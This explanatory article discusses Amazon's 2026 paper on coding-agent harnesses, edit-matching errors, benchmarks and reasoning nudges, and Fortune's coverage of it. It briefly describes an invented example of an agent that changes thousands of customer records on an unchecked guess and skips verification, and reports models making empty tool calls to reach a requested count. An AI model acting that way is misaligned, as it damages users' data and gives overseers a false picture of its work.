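# Amazon's June 2026 paper on AI agents that reason themselves off task

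## What Amazon published and how it was reported

In June 2026 scientists at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released research on how AI coding agents work and why they fail. A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by repeatedly choosing an action, having software carry it out and reading the result. The business magazine Fortune covered the research on 8 June in *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which presented it as a warning about agents that stray from their tasks. The article's summary line contains the strongest version of the claim: "unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble."

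In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that an agent's results depend heavily on the software between the model and its tools, and that faults in this software can keep a capable model from performing as well as it could. They built their own version of the software and ran 38 models with it. Their results matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of the 66 cases where one existed. Only one short section covers reasoning. In it, they write that a model that reasons for too long starts to assume things about its environment that it could have checked. The section doesn't report how often this happens, and the study doesn't compare agents supervised by a person with unsupervised ones.

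### How an agent fixes a bug

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. One of its functions gave wrong answers for some models that users had built from smaller ones. The cause was one line of code that filled part of a table with the number 1 instead of copying in a block of values. Replacing that line fixes the bug, which is now a test task for AI agents.

An agent's run on such a task begins with text containing the bug report, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model first writes out some reasoning, for instance that searching for the faulty function's name would be useful. This text, which a model writes before it acts or answers, is its chain of thought. The model then makes a tool call, which is a request to act, such as running a shell command or editing a file. In this example, it calls a command that searches the project for the function's name.

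A language model only produces text, so it cannot run the search itself. Another program, called the harness, has to read the request, run the command and send back the matching lines. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, likens the harness to an operating system around the model. The Amazon scientists built an open-source harness called Simple Strands Agent, or SSA. It runs a short loop that calls the model, carries out the tool calls and adds the results to the conversation. SSA offers few tools, mainly a command line and ways to view and edit files, and everything happens inside a container, an isolated environment on the computer.

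Once the search results are in the conversation, the model can ask to read the file, run a small script that reproduces the wrong answer, replace the faulty line, and then run the project's tests. Each result makes the conversation longer. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account when it chooses its next step. This text is its context window, and SSA compresses large outputs and trims old turns when the conversation grows too long. The model's only information about the project comes from this text and its training. If a harness shortens a long test report and cuts the line with the failure, the model will go on as if the test had passed, unless it checks again.

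When the model stops calling tools, the harness collects the changed files and the run ends. The full record of the run, with its reasoning, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory. Much of the paper is based on these records. On the Astropy bug, for example, Gupta and colleagues could see that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the whole repair in one edit, slightly past the midpoint of its run.

### The four benchmarks and pass@1

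The paper reports results on four benchmarks. Each is a fixed set of tasks, and a solution counts only if it passes automatic tests written in advance.

SWE-Bench-Verified has 500 tasks. Each gives the agent an open-source project and a reported issue to fix by changing the code. The Astropy bug is a fairly typical task, since most of the fixes are small and change only one file.

SWE-Bench-Pro has the same format, but the 731 tasks in its public set are harder and need more lines of code. On both SWE benchmarks, the harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. The grader applies the patch to a separate copy of the project and then runs the tests.

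Terminal-Bench-2 has 89 command-line tasks from software engineering, machine learning, security and other areas. The tasks do not belong to an existing code project, and they are graded in the same container where the agent worked. Unlike the two SWE benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-2 limits the time and computing resources for each task.

Deep-SWE, from DataCurve, has 113 tasks. They call for much larger repairs than those in either SWE benchmark, often across several files.

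The main score on all four is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so Gupta and colleagues ran each model five times on every task and averaged the results. Their formula, which comes from earlier work on code-writing models, covers the general case of k attempts:

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

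Here n is the number of runs on a task, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, all failed. With five runs and k = 1, the formula reduces to c/5, so a task solved in three of five runs adds 0.6 to the total. The same task adds 0.9 under pass@2, because only one of the ten possible pairs of runs contains two failures. A pass@2 score therefore isn't directly comparable to someone else's pass@1 score.

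A single attempt can include dozens of tool calls, several edits and any number of tests that the agent runs itself, but the agent can't try again after the grader has run. A chart caption in the Amazon Science post contradicts the paper's definition by describing pass@1 as the share of solutions that pass "after one round of corrections." The authors also count every failure against the score, including those caused by their own servers, because leaving out failed runs would have raised the score.

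### Dates, authors and versions

Lichtenberg's article came out on Monday 8 June 2026 and gives the same day for the release of the research. Amazon probably released only the blog post that day. The post now mentions a paper "just published on arXiv," the site where researchers share papers before formal publication. But the Northwest Quantum Nexus, a regional quantum-research group, has a copy of the post, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, on its website that is almost identical but lacks those words. Amazon seems to have added them when the paper went online later in June. The paper's reference list also suggests a later release, because two of its entries have an access date of 7 June, so the scientists were still working on the manuscript the day before the article appeared.

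The paper has five authors, all at AWS AI Labs: Gaurav Gupta, Vatshank Chaturvedi, Sudipta Sengupta, Jun Huan and Anoop Deoras. Lichtenberg credits the research to Gupta and Chaturvedi and quotes an interview with Deoras, who directs applied science for agentic AI at AWS. Much of what Deoras told Fortune goes beyond the paper.

The authors have revised the paper since June. The current text is the third version. It cites a Deep-SWE leaderboard as it stood on 15 September 2026, so it is at least three months younger than the news coverage. Deep-SWE itself is new compared with the blog post, which covers three benchmarks, and so are 17 recent models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The number of trajectories grew from about 138,000 to 153,990. Gupta and colleagues give the sum in full:

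| Part of the study | Models | Tasks | Runs per task | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified, SWE-Bench-Pro and Terminal-Bench-2 | 21 | 1,320 | 5 | 138,600 |
| Terminal-Bench-2 again, under a second setting | 13 | 89 | 5 | 5,785 |
| Deep-SWE | 17 | 113 | 5 | 9,605 |
| Total | 38 | | | 153,990 |

The 13 models in the second row also appear in the first, which is why the total is 38. They are the closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. The authors tested them on Terminal-Bench-2 with and without its time and memory limits.

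The revision changed some results and added others. According to the blog post, only one model's official score on SWE-Bench-Pro was higher than SSA's results could explain, but the third version reports four such cases. The post also says the SWE test environments gave no access to later versions of the project's code, whereas the revised paper reports that the public SWE-Bench-Pro containers do expose later history, which raised some models' scores. Figures from here on come from the third version unless the sentence names the blog post.

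### Where Fortune's statements come from

Three of the main points in Lichtenberg's article come from the research. One is the intent-execution gap, the paper's term for a mismatch between what the model meant and what the harness did, or between what happened and what the model was told. Lichtenberg fairly describes it as a breakdown where the model meets the harness, but doesn't mention that the mismatch can occur in either direction.

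The paper and the post both describe the danger of excessive reasoning, but Fortune's version is stronger. "The longer the chain of thought, the further the drift," Lichtenberg writes, which implies that the error grows steadily with the length of the reasoning. The scientists say only that a failure can set in when a model reasons for too long, and they do not plot one quantity against the other. The headline's phrase "straying off task" is partly based on the Amazon Science post, which mentions agents drifting from their original goal. But the post attributes that drift to clutter in the context window after a harness has made edits the model did not request. A reader who knows only the headline and the summary line would probably attribute it to reasoning.

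The third point is that evaluation conditions can move a benchmark score by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the blog post, that is the typical difference on Terminal-Bench-2 between runs with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits. Lichtenberg applies the figure to the reliability of the model's servers, network bandwidth and timeout settings. The post names server reliability and bandwidth as influences but gives no separate figure for either, though the revised paper gives a range of 5 to 10 points for each of several such factors. Both the post and the article use "benchmaxing" for raising scores by these means. Lichtenberg adds that, according to the research, the industry routinely manipulates or ignores evaluation conditions. The post does not make that accusation, but it warns that a higher score may partly reflect the infrastructure behind it.

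The phrase in the headline comes from the interview. Lichtenberg asked Deoras what happens when companies put agents into production without proper guardrails, and Deoras answered that "we may be flying blind." Deoras, a senior scientist, was expressing a worry about how companies use agents, which no experiment in the paper tests. The argument for sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can act without affecting live systems, also comes from the interview. SSA's agents worked in isolated containers as part of the test set-up, but the scientists did not measure whether sandboxes make agents safer in real use.

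Lichtenberg's article for Fortune adds its own comparison between benchmaxing and KiroRank, a leaderboard on which some Amazon employees had reportedly climbed by running AI agents on pointless tasks, and which Amazon shut down on 29 May. The comparison rests on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. The comparison is reasonable, but Deoras distinguished the two practices: the employees were using computing power to look productive, while benchmaxing concerns the conditions under which a whole industry tests its models.

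The word "unsupervised" is Fortune's as well. Here it means that no person checks each step the agent takes, whereas in machine learning it often refers to training on data without labels. All the benchmark runs in the study, successful or not, were unsupervised in Fortune's sense. The harness passed messages between the model and its tools until the run ended, and no reviewer stepped in. Because there were no supervised runs for comparison, the data cannot show how many of the errors, if any, a human reviewer would have caught.

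## How the software between a model and its tools causes errors

In the runs that Gupta and colleagues recorded, only the harness, and no person, stood between the model and the project's files. Any mistake the harness made therefore went straight into the files or into the text that the model read next.

Gupta and colleagues call such a mismatch the intent-execution gap. The harness can carry out something other than what the model intended, or give the model an incomplete or misleading account of what it did. The two problems make each other worse. For example, when the harness misplaces an edit and its report is too vague to reveal the mistake, the model plans its next step from a false picture of the code. If this happens often enough, a strong model may score about the same as a weaker one.

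The paper's abstract claims to "formalize" the gap, but the paper defines it only in words and never measures its size. The evidence for the gap has to come from particular failures and from what happened when someone fixed them.

### One cycle of Simple Strands Agent

Suppose an online shop has a bug that makes refunds appear in its accounts as positive amounts. SSA fills in a prompt template with the location of the shop's code and the text of the bug report, then sends it to the model. Each AI company's service formats replies differently, so SSA uses adapters to translate them into a common set of items: ordinary text, reasoning, tool calls, the reason the model stopped, and any errors. This lets the same loop run every model.

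Before SSA acts on a tool call, routines called hooks check the model's reply. They discard malformed calls and, by default, end a run after 500 rounds. SSA runs a valid call in the container that holds the shop's code, then adds the result to the conversation, paired with the call that produced it. In each cycle, the request changes from the model's raw output into the provider's format, then into SSA's format, then into a command. Information can be lost at each of these conversions and at the similar ones the result goes through on its way back.

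SSA comes with fifteen tools, but a model typically gets only two of them, a shell for running commands and a file editor. For most models, the editor works by string replacement, in which the model supplies a passage of existing text and its replacement. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that developers had independently settled on this method. It attributes this to developers discovering that exact matching is more reliable than line numbers when a model writes the change.

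Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured the risk of using line numbers to locate edits. The study took 640 edits to 224 Python files and established the correct result of each in advance. It then shifted or reindented the surrounding code before applying the edit, as can happen when a file changes after an agent has read it. When the code had moved by a single line, edits that relied on line numbers damaged 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never caused such damage, as long as the software refused ambiguous matches. Althoubi calls the unnoticed damage a silent failure. In a clean failure, the software refuses the edit and the agent can try again. SSA's editing rules are meant to turn silent failures into clean ones.

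### Edits that land in the wrong place

The shop's code contains two nearly identical functions:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return round(total, 2)

def refund_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return round(total, 2)
```

The model's reasoning is clearly about refunds, but its request to the editor contains only the text to replace, `total = sum(prices)`, and the new text, `total = -sum(prices)`. The old text occurs twice in the file, first in the code for orders and then in the code for refunds. An editor that replaces only the first match makes order totals negative and leaves refunds unchanged, while one that replaces every match makes both negative.

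SSA rejects the edit and prompts the model for more context. The model can then resend the request with the line `def refund_total(prices):` included, and the longer passage occurs only once.

This is a common weakness of string replacement. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compared edit formats on 97 cases in which the correct change was already known. Search-and-replace edits failed in 11, always because the text to be replaced appeared more than once. They followed a rule in the style of the coding agent Aider, which replaces the first match. In Althoubi's tests, adding a first-match rule to exact matching raised its rate of silent failures from zero to 2%.

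An edit can change the wrong line even when the text to be replaced appears only once in the file. Suppose the model tries to change the line `timeout = 10` to `timeout = 30` but names the wrong settings file. That file has no such line, but it does have `max_timeout = 100`, which contains the characters `timeout = 10` exactly once. A simple editor would turn that line into `max_timeout = 300`. This is valid Python, so no error appears, and the shop now waits five minutes for a reply instead of 100 seconds. SSA only accepts text that matches whole lines, so it rejects the request. Amazon Science mentions that short fragments can also match by accident in comments and quoted strings.

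Strict matching can also make an editor reject edits that are clear to a human reader. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) examined the records of several coding agents and found many edits that failed because the quoted text wasn't in the file, often due to small formatting differences. These failures were more common in runs that didn't solve the task. SSA therefore accepts quoted text that differs from the file in spacing or indentation, although its tool description instructs the model to match the text exactly.

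Althoubi's figures suggest that ignoring differences in spacing is a sensible compromise. In files whose text had been deliberately shifted and reindented, this method applied 57.1% of edits correctly, compared with 17.6% for exact matching, and neither method failed silently. A looser method that accepts similar text applied 97.7% correctly but put the other 2.3% in the wrong place without reporting an error. For edits with several separate parts, that share rose to 39%. These tests don't show how often real agents meet such problems.

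Failed edits may raise costs more than they reduce accuracy. *CODESTRUCT* (2026), which Gupta and colleagues cite, tested a tool that edits code by its structure instead of treating it as plain text. When agents had to use string replacement instead, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. The cost for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose by 38.7% because agents needed more attempts and checks.

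### Results that tell the model too little

An edit can go exactly where the model wanted and still do something unintended. Suppose the shop doubles its basic delivery fee. The model quotes three lines and sends back two:

```diff
 def delivery_fee(base_fee, handling):
-    fee = base_fee
-    fee += handling
+    fee = base_fee * 2
     return fee
```

The edit was supposed to change only the first line of the calculation, but the model left out the handling charge when it wrote the new text. The message "edit succeeded" would be true but wouldn't show that a line was missing. SSA instead returns a diff like the one above, which marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus, so the lost charge appears in the text the model reads before its next step. The model also doesn't have to reopen the file just to check that the edit worked. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often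 a model corrected a mistake after receiving a diff.

Commands can return too much text instead of too little. The shop's tests might produce this:

```text
collected 412 items
... 3,000 lines of log messages ...
FAILED tests/test_refund.py::test_partial_refund
1 failed, 411 passed
```

A harness that keeps only the beginning of a long output would cut the two lines that matter most. SSA keeps the beginning and the end and cuts the middle. This suits test programs, which usually print a summary last, but a warning halfway through a long installation log would still be lost. The model can avoid this loss by following the advice in SSA's description of its shell tool, which is to send the output of long-running commands to a file and inspect it afterwards.

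SSA returns each shell result with the command itself, its status, any error text and its exit code, which is normally zero for success and nonzero for failure. If a command runs out of time, SSA returns whatever output it has. The exit code alone can mislead. The search program `grep` returns a nonzero code when it finds nothing, and a test program does so when a test fails, even though both programs worked properly. The model also needs the text to tell whether a command broke or worked properly but gave an unwanted result.

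### Why a diff does not replace prevention

Amazon Science argues that the harness should refuse unclear edits even if it reports every change, because the model sees the report only after the damage is in the file. If the diff shows that the model has made the shop's orders negative, the model has to undo the edit, repair it or carry on with faulty code, and each choice takes effort away from the task.

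The repair also adds the bad diff, the reasoning about it, the second edit and the second diff to the context window. Amazon Science says this kind of clutter causes drift because unintended edits compete for the model's attention and suggest connections that don't exist.

That is plausible but unmeasured. Neither the post nor the paper compares runs with and without the extra text, or counts the agents that lost sight of the goal after a bad edit. The post also says that refusing ambiguous edits and requiring longer quotations greatly reduce errors, but it gives no figures.

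Other research supports part of the argument. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models, including larger ones, did worse once their context contained their own mistakes. The researchers had planted those mistakes in the text, and no real files were affected. The 2026 study separates errors in the agent's history from errors in its environment, and finds that removing an error from the history makes matters worse if the error is still in the environment. An agent with a clean history presumably has less reason to look for the damage.

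*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same project one after another, shows that the state of the files matters. Agents failed on the second or third bug 663 times. In 318 of those failures (48%), the agent could fix the bug when the earlier bugs had been repaired correctly, but not when it had to build on its own earlier work. The agents wrote the faulty repairs themselves, so these figures don't measure harness errors. But a misplaced edit by a harness would leave the same kind of damage in the files, and tidying the conversation wouldn't remove it. Such damage is a stronger reason for preventing harness errors than clutter in the conversation, and it is better supported by evidence.

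### A fault that cost 23 points

The paper contains one before-and-after measurement of a gap between model and harness, using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. In the first tests on SWE-Bench-Verified, the model solved 42% of the tasks, while OpenAI had published a score of 62%.

The model writes its reasoning, tool calls and final answers as one continuous stream, with special markers between the parts. Server software called vLLM splits the stream and passes each tool call to the harness in a standard format. Gupta and colleagues ran the model with fairly high randomness in its word choice, so it sometimes put a marker in the wrong place. vLLM then produced tool calls that were empty or had marker text attached to the tool's name.

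In one run, the model was working on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and tried to read about 40 lines of a file. A stray marker became part of the tool's name, and SSA rejected the call because no tool had that name. The error message accurately described the call SSA had received, but not the one the model had tried to make. The model couldn't see the marker and concluded that it had used the tool incorrectly. After a second attempt failed, it gave up on reading those lines and ran a search instead.

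The researchers noticed the problem when the server's reuse of its earlier processing sometimes dropped to zero in the middle of a run. A server can normally reuse that processing because each new request repeats nearly all of the previous one. The drop was a sign that the conversation coming back to the server no longer matched what the model had written. The researchers changed the server to report a corrupted reply as an error. SSA then requests a new reply before the bad one enters the conversation. The score rose to 64.64%.

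A gain of almost 23 points for the same model shows how much damage this type of error can do. The gain doesn't show how much the editing rules contribute, because the fault was in the server software and didn't involve ambiguous text or missing diffs. Gupta and colleagues report no similar test with those rules turned off.

### Differences between model families

Some of the gaps depend on which company made the model. OpenAI's GPT models prefer to change code with `apply_patch`, a command that takes a specially formatted block of text naming a file and listing the lines to remove and add. SSA's instructions for GPT models explain this format, and Amazon Science says performance suffers without it, though it doesn't say by how much. Both the post and the paper trace such preferences to the models' training.

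Grok 4.2, from xAI, often made incorrect calls to SSA's standard editor, a single tool that can view, create and change files depending on the options in the call. SSA instead gives Grok three separate tools for reading, editing and writing files, which together do essentially the same work. The reading tool also accepts several names for the same setting, such as `lineStart`, `startLine` and `from_line`, because Grok doesn't use one consistently.

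Most models benefit when a tool numbers each line of a file, but Grok had trouble separating the numbers from the code. A model that copies a line number into its next edit will quote text that isn't in the file. Amazon Science suggested that Grok's trouble came from how it splits text into units and distributes its attention over them. The current paper omits that explanation and recommends turning the numbers off. But in its published description of Grok's reading tool, SSA still describes the output as being in the style of `cat -n`, a command that numbers every line. If the numbers are off, that description creates a small intent-execution gap.

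On SWE-Bench-Verified, about 44% of Grok's calls to its file-writing tool failed. The tool can only create new files, and only inside the project's workspace. In 74% of the failures, Grok was trying to save a temporary script in `/tmp`, the usual folder for temporary files, which is outside the workspace. In the other 26%, it was trying to overwrite an existing file, for which it should have used the editing tool.

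Gupta and colleagues describe this as a mismatch with the tool's rules, not a failure of reasoning, and add that the model could recover by trying again. In their prompt, they tell the model to write a script that reproduces the bug but don't say where to save it, and `/tmp` is a reasonable choice. SSA provides this tool specifically for Grok, yet the tool rejected about a third of Grok's calls because they followed a common programming habit. Allowing the model to write to `/tmp` would probably have prevented most of the errors.

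SSA makes smaller adjustments for other models. It gives Gemini a tool for signaling that it has finished, and it gives two older Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a "think" tool that only records their reasoning. The prompts also differ, including in how strongly they urge a model to use its tools.

### Whether the principles hold for every model

These adapters are slightly at odds with the paper's search for principles that work across model families and new releases. Amazon Science calls the differences "minimal but nonzero." Gupta and colleagues reconcile the two by separating a rule from the form it takes. Every model should get an editor that doesn't guess and an accurate report of what happened, but one model may express an edit as a string replacement and another as a patch.

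This argument works well for ambiguous edits. If a passage occurs twice, a request to edit it is unclear whichever model sent it, and no experiment is needed to show that. The argument is weaker for feedback. A diff helps only if the model reads it correctly and gains more from it than it loses from the extra text. Line numbers also looked useful and harmless, but Grok did worse with them. Testing whether diffs help every model family would require running each family with and without them, but the paper only reports runs with the rules in place. Its results are compatible with general principles but don't test any of them separately.

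The adapters may also need regular maintenance. Gupta and colleagues warn that adjustments for one model can fail with the next, because behaviour changes as models improve. New training can remove a preference that earlier training produced. Other developers have nevertheless made similar choices, and SSA's adapters are modest by comparison. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that Aider has 13 edit formats for different models, and that the coding agent OpenCode uses string replacement or patches depending on what the model can do.

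### From SWE-agent to harness design

The idea that a model's tools affect its results is older than the Amazon paper. *SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang and colleagues at Princeton University, introduced the agent-computer interface, a set of commands and displays designed for a language model instead of a human programmer. The researchers kept the model the same, changed the interface, and solved substantially more tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent systems by Guo, Hao and colleagues, credits SWE-agent with first showing experimentally that interface design matters. SSA's prompts for the SWE benchmarks began as SWE-agent's templates.

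The Amazon scientists use a more specific test of a good interface: whether the harness carried out the model's intended action and accurately reported the result. This test is needed because an interface can be convenient for a model and still misapply its edits. The Amazon study also covers far more models, but its main experiment reverses SWE-agent's by keeping the harness nearly constant and changing the model. This design works well for finding out whether one harness can serve many models, but poorly for identifying which parts of the harness matter.

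By 2026, "harness" was a common term for this software and had its own research literature. Guo and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and they divide the harness into six parts that handle the model's input, what stays in its context, the agent's loop, its actions, stored state, and checks on the work. The intent-execution gap mainly concerns the parts for input and actions. A harness could handle both perfectly and still let an agent stop too early or skip the tests. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) take a similarly broad view in *Code as Agent Harness*, including memory, permissions and isolated environments. They list improving a harness without breaking what already works as an open problem.

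de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter definition. A harness must run a loop, offer tools, manage the model's context, and include at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. SSA's refusal of ambiguous edits is a good example of such a control. The tool description asks the model to quote a unique passage, but the protection comes from the code that rejects the edit when the model doesn't. The definition doesn't tie a harness to a specific model, and de Macedo adds that a good one gets reliable work out of different models, which is the purpose of SSA's adapters.

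A more radical proposal is to change the software that agents use. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) regards agent-computer interfaces as a temporary solution, needed only because today's programs are designed for people, and argues that new software should support direct use by machines. For code, this could mean that an agent selects a function by name instead of quoting its text. Such edits would still need careful checks. When Althoubi tested edits that replaced a whole function by name, 12.7% changed the wrong function because the file contained two with the same name.

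## Why long reasoning without checking goes wrong

Even if a harness places every edit correctly and reports it in full, the model still has to check the result. Fortune's warning about agents that reason for too long comes from a passage in the Amazon paper about models that don't check. According to Gupta and colleagues, a model that assumes things it could have checked may make tool calls with little basis or skip a check that the task needed. Amazon Science adds that these assumptions can seem coherent within the model's reasoning but not match the system's actual state.

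### From an assumption to a bad command

Suppose the online shop's refund emails show the wrong currency. The agent opens the file that builds the emails and sees a call to a function named `get_currency`, whose code is in another file. One command would display that code. Instead, the model keeps reasoning:

1. `get_currency` probably takes the currency from the customer's profile, as many shops do.
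2. Some profiles must lack a currency, so the function falls back to dollars.
3. The repair is to fill in the missing currencies from each customer's country.
4. The model writes a script that does this and runs it on the customer database.

The function actually reads a settings file, where someone typed the wrong currency code. The guess about profiles was the original mistake, and the rest follows sensibly from it, so rereading the argument probably wouldn't reveal the problem. The script changes thousands of customer records without an error message, but the emails stay wrong. If the model then assumes the repair worked and ends the run without producing a test email, it also skips the check that would have exposed the mistake.

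Safer editing rules and fuller reports would not have prevented this, because the model's intention was based on a false belief. The harness did what the model intended and described the result accurately, so there was no intent-execution gap.

Gupta and colleagues describe the failure in general terms and don't trace it through an actual run. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded a milder version in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tended to write out from memory what it took to be a project's original bug fix, but later abandoned it, so the assumption only wasted some text. This happened on SWE-Bench-Verified at nearly the same rate in every harness they tried, but almost never on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use. They therefore attribute the behavior to the model and the type of task.

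### How unchecked assumptions add up

A simple calculation shows why checking early helps. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose each assumption has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent. The chance that *n* assumptions in a row are all right is then 0.95 to the power *n*:

| Unchecked assumptions in a row | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
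| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

Suppose the agent stops after every five assumptions, checks them against the files, and redoes the group if any is wrong. A group passes 77% of the time, so the agent needs about 1.3 tries per group and makes about 26 assumptions to get twenty correct ones. An agent that checks only once, after all twenty, passes 36% of the time. If it starts again after each failure, it needs about 2.8 tries, or 56 assumptions. An agent that never checks makes only twenty assumptions but has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong.

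The checks don't have to be perfect. If each one catches only 80% of the faulty groups, the chance that a group is right when the agent moves on is

0.774 / (0.774 + 0.226 × 0.2) ≈ 0.945

and the chance that all four groups are right is 0.945⁴, or about 80%. Without checks it was 36%.

Real errors depend on one another. In the shop example, one wrong guess led to another. When errors cluster, more chains are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the faulty ones contain more errors. A model can also detect some contradictions by reasoning alone, and some wrong assumptions don't matter to the task.

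The formula also counts assumptions since the last check, not words. A model can write a thousand words comparing two repairs to a function it has already read without assuming anything new about the environment, but it can also make a disastrous guess in one sentence. Lichtenberg's account in Fortune, in which the drift grows with the length of the chain of thought, holds only if longer reasoning adds more unchecked assumptions.

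### Too little reasoning

Gupta and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a model reasons too little and uses its tools reactively. It explores superficially, repeats calls or makes them in a poor order. On the currency bug, such an agent might search the project for "currency," open the first six of forty matching files, reopen two of them, change a default value, run the tests and undo the change. Each result is accurate, but the agent doesn't use it to choose the next step.

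Zeng and colleagues measured something similar by running Kimi-K3 on the same tasks with reasoning off and at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting in many current models that roughly controls how much they reason. On SWE-Bench-Verified and a customer-service benchmark, the model's visible replies and tool calls contained about 12 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) with reasoning off as at low effort. Across all the tasks, turning reasoning on at low effort saved 1.48 million tokens and slightly raised the success rate.

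In another experiment, they deleted Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked and had it choose its action again from what was left:

| Reasoning deleted | Solved on SWE-Bench-Verified | Solved on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding only | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

In the middle row, another language model selected which reasoning to remove, cutting 41% on the first benchmark and 46% on the second. So the agent could do without much of the text, but it needed the rest.

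Agents that check their environment often can still fail to use what they find. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other ways to get resources they could no longer reach. Each attempt could seem reasonable on its own, but the agents failed to conclude that the resources were unavailable.

*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, a 2026 study of an agent on mathematics problems and general-assistant questions, found failures of both under-reasoning and over-reasoning. It links the cases it classed as under-reasoning to wrong or incomplete answers. The over-reasoning cases were slower, used more tokens and hit the token limit more often, without a proportional gain in results. They also involved more tool calls, which fits poorly with Amazon's account that excessive reasoning takes the place of tool calls, although the tasks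 were quite different from repairing code.

### The reasoning nudge

Gupta and colleagues try to balance the two failures with a reasoning nudge, a prompt instruction for the model to reason just enough to choose its next action, then use its tools to gather evidence instead of reasoning further.

The Amazon scientists found no single wording that worked for every model family. Claude models responded to prompts that included a number, such as "make 50+ tool calls" or an ideal count of 100. The exact figure didn't matter, as long as it pushed the model toward acting. The paper traces this style of prompt to Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scientists were adapting an existing technique.

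Gemini and Grok often made empty tool calls until they reached the requested number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for them. The empty calls are a small example of Goodhart's law, which Lichtenberg applied to Amazon's employee leaderboard. The number was meant to encourage checking, but some models reached it without checking anything. Calls with real content can also add nothing, and Zeng and colleagues list refetching unchanged information, such as rereading the same file, as one of four common kinds of waste.

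The prompts that Amazon published match this description only in part:

| Instruction about the amount of tool use | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times | Claude on SWE-Bench-Verified, except Sonnet 4.0; Qwen3.6 on Terminal-Bench-2 |
| Use tools as much as possible | Grok 4.2 on SWE-Bench-Verified |
| Make as many tool calls as you like | GPT models on all four benchmarks; Claude, Grok and the other Qwen models on Terminal-Bench-2; two Qwen3-Coder models on SWE-Bench-Verified; all models on Deep-SWE |
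| None | Gemini on the two SWE-Bench benchmarks and Terminal-Bench-2; Claude, Grok and Qwen on SWE-Bench-Pro; Sonnet 4.0 and the remaining Qwen models on SWE-Bench-Verified |

The table covers the 21 models in the main study and the 17 on Deep-SWE. Gemini's prompts for the first three benchmarks contain neither form of the nudge, even though the paper says the general wording suited Gemini. The researchers may have tried that wording in earlier runs and dropped it.

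All the published templates tell the model that its thinking should be thorough and can be very long. Claude's prompt on SWE-Bench-Verified also asks for more than 100 tool calls, so it encourages more checking without asking the model to think less. The SWE prompts encourage checking more directly by telling the agent to reproduce the bug before editing and rerun the same script afterwards, and the Terminal-Bench-2 prompts tell it to write tests for its work.

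### No test with and without the nudge

The paper does not compare the same model on the same benchmark with and without the nudge, either in its main text or in its appendices on configurations and prompts. Claude models had a numerical target on SWE-Bench-Verified and none on SWE-Bench-Pro, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks. Sonnet 4.0 ran on SWE-Bench-Verified without the target, but it is older and weaker than the Claude models that had one.

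The statements about what helped each family are therefore observations by people who watched many runs. They are credible, particularly the one about empty calls, which are easy to spot in a trajectory. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how many calls were empty, how many more useful checks Claude made, or whether any score rose. The nudge could have a large effect on the number of tasks solved or almost none.

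Other research gives mixed reasons to expect an effect. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that lightweight aids meant to structure a coding agent's reasoning changed it little. The models mostly carried their usual patterns of reasoning into the new format. But Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 could produce more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort setting. The software around a model can evidently change how much it reasons, but it is less clear whether one sentence in a prompt can do the same.

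### A clue from command batching

The scientists noticed a related difference between model families when they let agents run several commands in one tool call. They tried this, called batching, to stay within Terminal-Bench-2's time limits. An agent can list a project's files, read its introduction and search for a function in a single call, without waiting for the model to reply between commands.

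Batching works best when the commands don't depend on each other. According to SSA's description of one batch tool, the model should send a single command if it needs to see the output before choosing the next. If it batches dependent commands anyway, it has to predict what the first will do before writing the second, much as a model does when it reasons for a long time without checking.

According to Gupta and colleagues, batching led Claude to spend less effort on exchanges with the container and more on reasoning. Amazon Science says the added reasoning time tended to cancel out the time batching saved. Gemini and Grok did better with batching because it didn't make them reason more. The researchers see this as the same trade-off as before, with a different best balance for each model family.

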